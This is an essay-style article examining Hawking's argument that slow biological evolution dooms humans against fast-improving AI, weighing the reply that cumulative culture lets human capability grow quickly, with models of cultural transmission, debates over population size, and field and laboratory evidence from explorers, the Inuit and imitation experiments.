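# Cumulative culture and the argument that slow biological evolution dooms humans

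## Hawking's argument and the reply from culture

According to the slowness argument, artificial intelligence (AI) will supersede humans because AI improves quickly, while humans improve only at the pace of biological evolution. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the argument its best-known wording in 2014. A common answer, the cultural reply, is that human capability grows mainly through culture, tools and institutions. These change much faster than genes, so the speed of genetic change does not limit how fast human capability can grow. Defenders of Hawking's conclusion answer with the capture reply, that AI can also use culture, tools and institutions, and might take them over. The dispute belongs as much to anthropology and evolutionary biology as to computer science, and it depends largely on which speeds one compares.

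### Hawking's statements

Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. In December 2014 an interviewer asked him about a new version of that system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest the next word. Hawking said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that primitive AI had proved very useful, but that a machine able to match or surpass people would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". He added, "Humans, who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded."

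Hawking also said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", which is a much stronger claim than supersession. Supersession means that humans lose their decisive role in the economy, in knowledge or in government, whether or not they survive. When farmers bought tractors, they stopped depending on horses for the harvest, but horses did not die out. The philosopher Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, likewise distinguishes a threat to human existence from a threat to human significance. An argument from speed can at most establish supersession. Concluding that humans would go extinct requires further premises, which slow evolution does not supply, about what the AI would do with its position.

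Hawking gave figures for this contrast in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. He said genetic engineering would let people "improve the human race", but the benefits would take about 18 years to appear, presumably because an engineered child has to grow up. Computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, a pattern known as Moore's law. At that rate, both would double twelve times in 18 years, a 4,096-fold increase.

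The comparison is odd, though, because it sets a human achievement against human genes. Engineers produced each doubling in computers with methods they had learned from earlier engineers, which makes Moore's law a rather good example of fast human culture. Hawking's figures show humans falling behind only if computers start to improve without depending on people, which is why his argument depends so heavily on computers redesigning themselves.

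### The argument in premises

Written out, the slowness argument looks like this:

1. Once AI matches human ability, it redesigns itself, ever faster.
2. Human ability improves only as fast as biology allows, which is slowly.
3. Of two competitors, the one that improves more slowly loses.
4. So AI will supersede humans.

Premise 1 is a claim about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how fast and how abrupt takeoff would be. Two savings accounts illustrate the disagreement. At a fixed 5 per cent a year, a balance doubles about every 14 years. If the bank instead raises the interest rate as the balance grows, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Premise 1 describes the second kind of growth, in which better AI does better AI research, which yields better AI sooner. The idea predates Hawking's interview, and his later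 chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* credits it to the mathematician Irving Good, in 1965. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, treat such accelerating growth as possible. They add that in finite systems frictions usually make growth level off into an S-curve long before it becomes explosive, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research, which AI has only just begun to automate.

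In 2014 all this was remote. As of December 2026, AI can solve problems that defeated human experts for generations. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). A day later, specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). AI can also translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, one of the engineering feats that Genewein and colleagues list.

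Premise 3 is false as a general rule. Bacteria evolve far faster than humans but have not superseded them, partly because people have soap, sewers and antibiotics, and a car does not supersede its driver. The premise becomes plausible when both sides compete for the same role, one kind of ability decides the outcome, and the gap in that ability keeps growing. Chess meets these conditions, but it is less obvious that science or government does.

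Someone who makes the cultural reply can leave premises 1 and 3 alone. The reply is a denial of premise 2.

### Culture, and how it accumulates

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* uses a standard definition of culture as information that affects individuals' behaviour and that they acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social transmission. Culture includes knowing how to tie a shoelace and which side of the road to drive on, but not sneezing.

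Cumulative culture is culture in which people keep improvements and build on them, until it holds skills that no individual could invent alone. Nobody could have invented the bicycle alone, for example, without existing metalworking, wheels or rubber. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce the process to four conditions: someone changes a behaviour or a product, others learn the change socially, it improves performance, and the sequence repeats to produce further improvements. A bread recipe can meet all four if a baker starts resting the dough overnight, the neighbours copy the habit because the loaf is better, and a grandchild improves the loaf again with a hotter oven. The process is usually compared to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

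The conditions for cumulative culture exclude many cases. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat the hard-boiled eggs that experimenters give them, but no meerkat improves on the habit. First names go in and out of fashion without getting better. A trick that its inventor never passes on also doesn't qualify, because it is lost when the inventor dies.

Homing pigeons also meet the conditions. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton review, researchers paired a pigeon that knew a route with one that did not, then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer. After five such generations, the pairs flew shorter routes than pigeons that had flown alone or with the same partner throughout. But improvement stops once the route is as short as possible. Human culture has no apparent limit of this kind, probably because people combine separate lines of invention and find new uses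 for old parts. For example, shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges first made for cathedral and castle doors, and the car gave people a reason to explore new tyre designs. The lack of a limit is important to the cultural reply because a competitor whose skills stopped improving would eventually lose to anything that kept improving, however slowly.

The basic evidence against premise 2 is that human abilities differ enormously between peoples whose brains hardly differ. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, whom Mesoudi and Thornton quote, compare peoples from different habitats. The !Kung of the Kalahari know how to find water in a desert and make arrow poison, while the Inuit know how to live on tundra and ice. Both peoples have the same kind of brain, so genetic change did not equip each one separately for its surroundings.

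Genes still matter in Boyd and Richerson's approach, known as dual-inheritance theory, which holds that humans inherit through both genes and culture and that each shapes the other. For example, people learn to cook from other people, but over many generations cooked food also changed which bodies did well, and smaller teeth and shorter guts became good enough. Someone making the cultural reply carefully would therefore accept that genetic evolution gave humans the ability to learn, and claim only that people need not change genetically for their stock of skills to grow. Not everyone accepts even that claim. Mesoudi and Thornton report that some evolutionary psychologists give culture hardly any role and explain complex behaviour by genetic evolution and clever individuals.

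Another version of the reply does not rely on culture. In *Stephen Hawking's warning on end of the human race is wrong*, published in the *Irish Times* soon after the interview, Ahlstrom objected that slow evolution has left people with large brains that learn very quickly. That is true, but what a person learns is lost when they die unless somebody else picks it up, so quick learning alone gives no lasting growth. Ahlstrom relied instead on the idea that human minds are creative and computers are not, which is very hard to maintain after the Riemann proof.

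### Hawking's own cultural reply

Hawking had given the reply from culture himself in the lecture *Life in the Universe* (1996), eighteen years before the interview. He put the useful information in human DNA at perhaps a hundred million bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A paperback novel holds about two million bits, so a person's genes hold as much as about fifty novels. A national library of five million books holds ten trillion bits, a hundred thousand times as much as the genes.

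The rates differ even more. Since the human line split from the apes several million years ago, useful DNA has changed by a few million bits, or roughly one bit a year. Publishers brought out about 50,000 new books in English each year, containing a hundred billion bits. Hawking admitted that most of this was garbage, but concluded that "we are more than just our genes." If only one bit in a hundred thousand is useful, books still add a million useful bits a year, against one for DNA. The calculation is crude, because bits of text and DNA have different functions and neither measures ability, but no plausible correction would close so wide a gap.

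The rest of the lecture suggests why Hawking nonetheless spoke in 2014 as if humans could change only as fast as their genes. He divided the history of life into a Darwinian phase of about three and a half billion years, a phase of "external transmission" through language and books that has lasted some ten thousand years, and a coming phase in which living things, or machines, design themselves. He treated culture as real and fast, but "a very short interlude". In 1996 he expected the first self-designers to be genetically engineered people. Unimproved humans would be unable to compete with them and would die out "or become unimportant". Machines would come later. By 2014 he had given AI the main role, and his sentence no longer mentioned culture.

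The lecture also contains a better version of premise 2. However fast written knowledge grows, people still read it with brains that evolved over hundreds of thousands of years. Hawking reckoned that reading through a national library at a book a day would take about 15,000 years, so people must specialise ever more narrowly, and knowledge cannot keep growing exponentially for long. In this version, biology limits how fast people can absorb culture, rather than fixing what humans can do.

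That is a serious point, and the fact that culture changes faster than genes does not answer it. A defender of the cultural reply can say that culture gets round the limits of single brains through specialisation, so no one has to read the whole library if enough people each read a shelf and talk to one another. Only evidence about how groups of people gain and lose skills can decide whether specialisation is a bottleneck, as Hawking thought, or a division of labour. Hawking's later advice fits the cultural view better than the 2014 sentence does. *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* ends by describing a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it, and that kind of wisdom does not come from mutations.

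### What the reply leaves open

Even if premise 2 is wrong, the conclusion can still be true, because the argument works just as well with the weaker premise that human ability, including what culture adds to it, improves more slowly than AI does.

In a toy calculation, ability is a single number, humans start a thousand times ahead of AI, and AI's ability doubles every year. If human ability stays fixed, as premise 2 nearly implies, AI catches up in ten years, since ten doublings multiply its ability by about a thousand. If culture doubles human ability every two years, which is extremely generous, AI still catches up in twenty years, only ten years later. The human lead lasts only if culture keeps pace with AI, and being a million times faster than genes does not ensure that.

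Genewein and colleagues give a reason to doubt that human culture would keep pace with AI. People can pass on what they know only through speech, writing or demonstration, which are all slow, and the learner has to rebuild the knowledge. A computer can copy an AI system exactly, including everything the system has learned. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the cultural evolution of very advanced AI, which does not yet exist, would eventually be much faster than human cultural evolution is now. That would turn the reply from culture into a reason for concern, because if culture is what made humans powerful, a machine that outdoes them at culture should worry them more than one that is merely clever.

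Still, the toy calculation wrongly treats humans and AI as separate. People use AI, so its gains are partly theirs. Genewein and colleagues face this problem in defining superintelligence as AI far above human level. They note that better technology and textbooks raise human performance, and that in the extreme case humans could match any machine by first building it and then using it. To get a fixed standard, they have to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010, but outside a definition, human performance can't be held fixed in this way.

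The dispute involves three questions that need different evidence. One is whether human competitiveness depends on genetic change. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it does not, because human power comes from knowledge and tools. If they are right, premise 2 is false, and the argument fails in the form Hawking gave it on the BBC.

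Whether culture changes fast enough is a separate question, to be settled by measurement. The relevant comparison is between the speed of AI and the speed of whatever part of culture would have to change in time. A new programming technique may spread in weeks, while the law that governs its use takes years. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) warns that the rapid cultural change that might help people reduce existential risks also lets them develop and spread existentially dangerous technologies.

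The remaining question is whether humans will keep control of culture. Tools, laws and scientific methods have so far needed people to invent, teach and use them, so as culture grew, humans could do more. AI could allow culture to grow without increasing what humans can do. A laboratory might double its output every year with machines that propose experiments, run them and train the next machines, while its scientists understand less of the work each time. The laboratory's culture would be fast enough by any measure, but the scientists would have lost their decisive role in it.

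## Models of how populations gain and lose skills

A skill survives only as long as new people keep learning it, and they tend to learn it slightly worse than their teachers did. Whether culture grows or shrinks therefore depends on whether people add improvements faster than copying loses them. Several researchers have modeled this balance mathematically. Their models bear on the cultural reply because the learners' brains stay the same throughout. If the models are roughly right, human ability can rise or fall a long way without any genetic change.

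### Why culture can outpace genes

In dual-inheritance theory, culture is a second inheritance system that can change faster than genetic inheritance, partly because people pass on what they learn during their lives. A rower's daughter can inherit the better oar he carved but not the muscles he built by rowing. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, so a population has to wait for a useful one, but a fisher whose net keeps tearing can look for a better knot, test it the same week and show it to a nephew. Henrich (2004) draws a similar contrast in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* for things a population has lost by accident. Low mutation rates keep a lost gene from coming back, whereas people on a cold island can think of warm clothes again.

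The other reason is that people learn from many others besides their parents. Suppose that an attempt to learn a skill from someone who has it succeeds nine times in ten. If everybody learns from only one parent, the share of people with the skill falls by a tenth each generation, and after ten generations about a third still have it. If everybody also gets a second try with some other adult, the share settles at about 99 per cent. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) makes the same point more generally.

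Culture also has a shorter generation time when people learn from others their own age. A gene takes twenty years or more to pass from one person to the next, but one adult can learn a technique from another in an afternoon.

### Henrich's model

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools at older Tasmanian sites, but none from roughly the last 3,500 years. Henrich wanted to explain how people could lose useful skills without becoming less clever.

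The model follows one skill, such as making barbed spears, among N people who learn from each other. Each person has a skill score, and the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. β measures how widely the scores spread, and the average score is 0.577β above the most common score.

1. The best of N people stands above the average person by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. In a larger group, the best person is further ahead.
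2. Everyone in the next round copies that best person, imperfectly. The most common result falls short of the master's score by α, and the results again have spread β. The average copy falls short by slightly less, α − 0.577β, because a few lucky or inventive learners pull the average up.
3. The new average is therefore the old one, plus the master's lead, minus the average loss in copying.

This gives Henrich's equation:

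change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A skill that is hard to copy has a large α, which pulls the average down. The spread β comes from blunders as well as guesses and experiments, but it pushes the average up because the next round of learners copies only the best result.

To put numbers in, let β be 1 point and α be 9. The average copy is then 8.42 points worse than the master's work. Among 4,000 people the master leads the average by 8.29 points, which does not quite cover the loss, so average skill slips by 0.13 points a round. Among 10,000 people the lead is 9.21 points and average skill rises by 0.79. The break-even population is e^(α/β − 0.577), or about 4,550. (Henrich's own discussion of this case has 4,000 people still gaining slowly, but the formula puts them just below the line.)

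| People learning from each other | Change per round, easier skill (α/β = 7) | Change per round, harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |

With the harder skill, a learner surpasses the master about once in 8,100 attempts. A group of 10,000 produces at least one such learner in about seven out of ten rounds, and a group of 1,000 in about one out of nine. A small group can therefore lose the craft even if it sometimes has brilliant spear makers, because they appear too rarely.

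A population of only about 620 people is enough to maintain the easier skill, so a shrinking population can lose difficult crafts while improving simple ones. That fits Henrich's reading of Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools disappeared. N counts only the people who might practise a craft, so it is smaller than the number of inhabitants. Henrich starts with an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians, excludes children, older people and whichever sex did not practise the craft, and arrives at about 800. Regular contact with neighbours would raise N, but the flooding of the land bridge had ended such contact.

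The values of α and β are only illustrations, so the figure of 4,550 is not an estimate for any real craft. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would measure α and β for real tools. The shape of the equation matters more than these values. Because the equation depends on the logarithm of N, going from 1,000 people to 2,000 helps as much as going from four billion to eight billion. Each one-unit increase in α/β multiplies the population needed by about 2.7. Eight billion people who all copied the same master could sustain a ratio of about 23, which is not much more than the 9 that a small town can sustain.

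Adding people is a poor way to keep up with skills that keep getting harder, and on this point the model partly supports Hawking's worry about the limits of single brains. Making the skill easier to copy works much better. A manual that lowers α by one β helps as much as multiplying the population by 2.7.

The equation also lets skill rise or fall forever, which is unrealistic. Alex Mesoudi, who rederives and simulates it in the tutorial *Model 9*, suggests letting α grow with the level of skill, since advanced skills are harder to learn. Skill would then rise more slowly as the craft advanced and stop rising when losses matched gains. A larger population would reach a higher level, but its skill would also stop rising unless people found better ways to teach.

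### How faithful copying has to be

In a simpler model, a skill passes along a chain of people, and each handover succeeds with probability p. The expected number of people who hold the skill, counting the first, is 1 + p + p² + ... = 1/(1 − p). Better teaching raises p, and this lengthens the chain more when p is already high. If copying succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chain has 10 people on average. At 95 per cent it has 20, and at 99 per cent it has 100. Raising p from 50 to 55 per cent lengthens the chain only from 2 people to about 2.2. For a computer file p is practically 1, which is one reason to take exact copying between AI systems seriously.

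The longer a skill lasts, the more time people have to improve it or combine it with another. Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated this in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. Each simulated group started with two of ten possible basic skills and went through 5,000 events. At each event, the group invented a basic skill, combined two skills, refined one or lost one. They used the rate of loss as a stand-in for poor copying rather than modeling individual learners.

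The rate of loss mattered most, and on its own explained 75 per cent of the variation in a combined measure of how rich and complex the culture became. The rate of combination explained 30 per cent, and the rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when losses made up no more than half of all events, and it became much richer once they fell to 40 per cent. The halfway threshold is largely to be expected, because every event either adds a skill or removes one, and a culture that mostly loses skills has to shrink. But loss remained the most important factor when Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently.

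The finding that invention has a weak effect deserves more caution. In their model, Lewis and Laland did not allow anyone to create a complex, highly useful skill in one step. They justify this by noting that lone heroic inventors are mostly a myth in the history of technology. This is a good defence for human inventors, but it may not hold for a very capable AI.

They also noted in 2012 that nobody had measured how faithfully any species copies, so the models cannot yet show how far above the threshold humans are. The models also place the threshold at different levels. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulated brains and learning evolving together. Social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed 0.85 if social learning was already common, but fidelity had to be almost perfect if most individuals began by learning alone. *The evolution of high-fidelity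 social learning* (2020) also suggests that the conditions for accurate copying are strict, which could explain why many animals learn from each other but few build up a culture.

Humans have long used culture to keep improving how accurately they pass on skills. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (the "collective brain" is a whole population inventing and storing knowledge) lists some of the methods. In many hunter-gatherer societies, adults let children watch, perhaps slowing the action down. Many herding peoples teach more explicitly, and industrial societies introduced compulsory schooling. People have also broken skills into simpler steps and found general principles that make details easier to remember. This is a strong point for the cultural reply, because culture improves the process by which it grows.

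### When copying pays

Richerson and Boyd argue that imitation is worthwhile when the environment changes too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for other people's experience to remain useful. If nothing changes for a hundred thousand years, genes can build in the right behaviour and nobody needs to learn it. When everything changes every year, other people's knowledge is already out of date, and it is better to find things out for oneself.

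AI could make the conditions of human life change faster. If a woman learns a trade at 20 and 2 per cent of her knowledge goes out of date each year, about 60 per cent of it is still good when she teaches it at 45. If 10 per cent goes out of date each year, only about 7 per cent is still good by then. Her apprentice would then do far better to copy someone who trained last year, whose knowledge is still 90 per cent current.

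Faster change therefore makes genes even less relevant, as the cultural reply holds, but it also makes what the young learn from the old less useful. People can respond by copying whoever is doing well now. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, cites a model by Nakahashi and colleagues that predicts this when conditions change over time. Copying the majority works better when conditions differ from place to place. But if practices go out of date faster than people can learn them, nobody is worth copying, even though culture changes a million times faster than genes. Different skills would reach that point at different times, since changes in software don't make carpentry out of date.

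A computer tournament shows how the right way to copy depends on what a culture has already achieved. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes the tournament, which offered €25,000 in prizes and received 51 programs, each a set of rules for the members of a simulated population. There were 100 possible behaviours, most with small payoffs, and the payoffs changed at random. In each round, a member could use a behaviour it knew, discover a new one, copy one from another member or refine one it already had. Members earned payoffs only by using behaviours, so they earned nothing in rounds they spent learning.

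Refining did not generally benefit the refiner, who gave up turns to improve a behaviour that others then copied. Everyone did better in a population with a history of refinement, but individuals usually did better still by leaving the refining to others. Miu and colleagues call this the refinement paradox. The best programs got round it by refining only when the gain was likely to outweigh the lost turns. In 60 per cent of the simulations in which members could refine, the population reached the highest possible level of refinement.

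At that stage, a much cruder strategy did well: copying one behaviour from anybody and using it for life. These blind copiers lost to the clever refiners where refinement was low, because most of what they could copy was poor, but they took over where refinement was high, because almost anything they copied was good. Similarly, someone who buys the same phone as a friend will do nearly as well as someone who spends a month comparing processors, because engineers have already refined every phone in the shop.

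Miu and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people copy so uncritically. But the result depends on the assumption that refinements to a behaviour keep their full value when its basic payoff changes, as if a century of improvements to film cameras still counted after digital cameras arrived. Fast technological change would undermine that assumption. If AI makes whole techniques obsolete, a blind copier may end up with a highly refined skill that no one needs. The simulated populations also converged on very few behaviours, and the tournament had no move for combining two of them. Combination was the most productive kind of creativity in Lewis and Laland's main simulations, so the loss of variety could do more harm than the tournament scores suggest.

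### The dispute over population size

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects Henrich's model and others that make population size decisive. Its main theoretical objection is that real learners do not find and copy the best performer. In simulations where people copy the most common behaviour, or only a parent of the same sex, larger populations are no more skilled than smaller ones. If people copy at random, size matters only within a certain range. The paper also cites several studies of small-scale societies that found children learn mainly from their parents.

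Henrich and colleagues replied later that year that the assumption is a cautious one. If a small population loses skills even when everybody finds the best teacher, it will lose them faster when people choose badly. Nor does everybody have to copy the best. The 2004 paper already has a version in which people do so only some of the time and otherwise copy their parents. If they copy the best a tenth of the time, skill changes at a tenth of the speed, but the break-even population stays where it was. Only if nobody ever copies a better performer does population size stop mattering. (This version treats copying from parents as costing nothing on average. If children lose skill there too, the population presumably has to be larger.)

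Henrich and colleagues also read the field studies differently, arguing that people first learn from their parents and later switch to anyone they see doing better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans. McElreath and Strimling, in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, call the evidence about learning from parents ambiguous. But Henrich and colleagues' argument requires only a little copying of successful people, and it is hard to believe that any society has none.

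That settles the matter better for losses than for gains. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) found that the model's account of skill loss largely holds if skills follow an ordinary bell curve. But he pointed out that assuming learners choose their teachers perfectly is cautious when explaining a loss and generous when explaining a gain. The cultural reply is about gains, so it can't rest on the 2004 equation alone. It also needs the other models that Henrich and colleagues list, many of which drop the assumption and still link population size or contact to cumulative culture, at least under some conditions.

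The critics have the better case so far on the facts about Tasmania. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which are harder to make, although the model predicts that people lose the hardest skills first. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it, which may be true of the theory, but the model was built to explain Tasmania.

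Vaesen and colleagues then counted the studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Two of the eight studies found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not. Henrich and colleagues object that many of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A band of 200 that trades and marries across half a continent may share information with many thousands of people. The objection is fair and follows from how Henrich defined population size, N, in 2004. But it makes the theory hard to refute until somebody measures who learns from whom, and it would also weaken any favourable study that used census figures.

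The results also seem to depend on how people get their food. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, risk predicts the complexity of toolkits better than population density does, and quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of all tests failed to support the population hypothesis. The hypothesis has had more support among farmers and herders. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 such groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* notes that laboratory studies have also tended to favour larger or partly connected groups.

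Specialisation may explain some of the difference. Larger societies often have full-time smiths and carpenters, who get better because they practise all day. As Vaesen and colleagues observe, this would make tools more complex even though fewer people learn each craft, which is the reverse of Henrich's mechanism. Someone defending the cultural reply can accept either explanation, because both attribute the changes to how people live and learn, and neither requires smiths and foragers to differ genetically.

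## What field cases and experiments show about human groups

Researchers have mostly tested Henrich's model of how groups gain and lose skills against data from old tools and censuses. Studies of lost explorers, small children and laboratory students offer more direct evidence on whether human competence lies more in groups and their traditions than in individual brains.

The psychologist Steven Pinker holds the main rival view. Animals and plants defend themselves with speed, shells and poisons, which take many generations to evolve. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) argues that people get past these defences within a lifetime because they can reason about cause and effect, cooperate and talk. One of his examples is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters had smoked the burrow and dug several holes without success. One hunter then tied a knot in a vine, pushed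 it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the animal at once.

Pinker attributes human success to cooperation and language as much as to reasoning, not to general intelligence alone. He also agrees that the Inuit owe their life in the Arctic much more to parkas and harpoons than to genetic changes. The dispute is over how people developed such tools. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that no individual is clever enough to work them out, and that they grew out of many small improvements that people often did not understand.

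The slowness argument is stronger if human success rests mainly on reasoning power that genes supply, because a machine that reasons better would threaten that success directly. If success rests mainly on traditions, the machine would have to acquire those first.

### Lost explorers

In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now Arctic Canada. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that when food ran short the crews tried to escape on foot, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the area for centuries, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat".

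Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe what a Netsilik hunter had to know to catch a seal in winter. He found a breathing hole under the snow, sniffed it to check that a seal still used it, and felt its shape with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He then covered most of the hole again, hung a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Each step is easy enough to follow once someone has shown it, but a hungry sailor new to the Arctic is unlikely to guess the whole sequence.

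The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. The Norwegians had not evolved for life on the island, but in two winters they learned enough from the Netsilik to live there.

Boyd and colleagues point to a similar case in Australia. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing the continent. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground into flour. The explorers then made nardoo flour themselves, ate plenty of it and kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the way the Yandruwandha prepared it probably removed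 much of the danger. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

These stories are weaker evidence than they first seem. People write books about expeditions that end in disaster, so explorers who got by are probably underrepresented. Franklin's crews were also far larger than Amundsen's party of seven or the small groups in which the Netsilik lived, and even expert hunters might not have been able to feed so many. Scurvy, and perhaps lead from their food tins, had weakened Franklin's men. The two expeditions therefore differed in numbers and health as well as skill, and we cannot infer from them what Franklin's men would have invented in twenty years instead of two.

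Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes how 27 Americans under Isaac Strain got lost in the Panamanian rainforest in 1854. Although they were experienced frontiersmen and monkeys did well in the same forest, they could not make a working replacement when their fishhook broke, and they repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a toad. Six died before a British survey team with local guides rescued the rest.

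People don't always learn useful skills from neighbours who have them. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* reports that the medieval Norse in Greenland exchanged objects with the Inuit but never took up harpoons, and attributes this to the very different ways the two peoples lived and learned. Even a group of intelligent people can fail because it doesn't learn from its neighbours.

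The best case is the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed their older, knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. This left them without kayaks, bows or fish spears, so they could no longer hunt caribou and could hunt seals for only part of the year. They remembered the lost tools but could not make them. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with all three, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. Their population, which had been falling, then grew.

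The Polar Inuit knew the country, needed the tools badly and knew that such tools were possible. If individual reasoning were enough, somebody should have worked out how to build a kayak in those forty years. The case involves only one small population, and much of the evidence comes from visiting explorers, but it is hard to explain on Pinker's view unless he gives inherited knowledge a much larger role.

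### Copying steps that seem pointless

If useful skills contain steps that nobody understands, learners do better to copy every step. Children seem inclined to do this, and chimpanzees much less so. In 1993 Katherine Nagell, Raquel Olguin and Michael Tomasello showed two-year-old children and chimpanzees how to use a rake to pull in an object that was out of reach. Some watched a demonstrator use the rake with its teeth down, which let the object slip between them. Others watched the demonstrator first turn the rake over and then use the solid edge, which worked better. The children tended to use whichever method they had seen, even the worse one. The chimpanzees raked in much the same way regardless of which method they had seen.

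In later experiments, an adult opened a puzzle box with a reward inside, using a mixture of necessary and useless actions. Children copied even the visibly useless steps, a behavior psychologists call overimitation. Chimpanzees mostly skipped those steps and so opened the box more efficiently.

Copying a practice exactly can be safer than reasoning about it, even though the chimpanzees look like the better thinkers in the laboratory. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that the amounts that do long-term harm are too small to taste. A cook who sensibly stops soaking the roots once the bitterness has gone may slowly poison the family, so she is safer doing exactly what her grandmother did.

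Fijian food taboos are better evidence against the view that people first understand a practice and then share their understanding. The taboos stop pregnant women from eating certain sea creatures that often carry toxins, and they reduce poisoning. The women share the taboos but explain them quite differently. If someone had worked out the danger and told others, the explanation would probably have spread along with the rule.

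Boyd and colleagues also have a theoretical argument against Pinker's side, which had treated learning from others mainly as a way to save effort. Suppose that finding this season's best fishing spot brings in ten fish but takes time in which the searcher could have caught three, for a net gain of seven. Someone who copies a searcher gets all ten, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy other copiers, whose information comes from last season and is less reliable. Copying stops spreading when copiers also average seven fish, which is what everyone got before anyone copied.

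So copying raises the average only if it also improves what there is to copy. This could happen if people search on their own when the signs are clear and copy when they aren't, start from a bow others have improved, or combine the best parts of several people's bows. The argument is sound, but it doesn't refute Pinker, who also says people build on each other's discoveries.

### A wheel that students improved without understanding it

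In 2019 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his team tested whether a technology can improve while its users' understanding stays the same. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could slide in or out. Weights close to the axle help the wheel speed up, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start.

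The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they had produced. The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible 154 or so. Afterwards the students predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.6 correct predictions and the fifth averaged 4.5.

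In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors, and only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got a complete one. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

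False theories may sometimes help, though. In parts of the Americas, people traditionally cook maize with wood ash or another alkali, which releases a vitamin that prevents pellagra. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, suggest that a cook who wrongly believed the alkali removed ritual impurities might soak the kernels longer or rinse them better, and so improve the recipe faster than random changes would.

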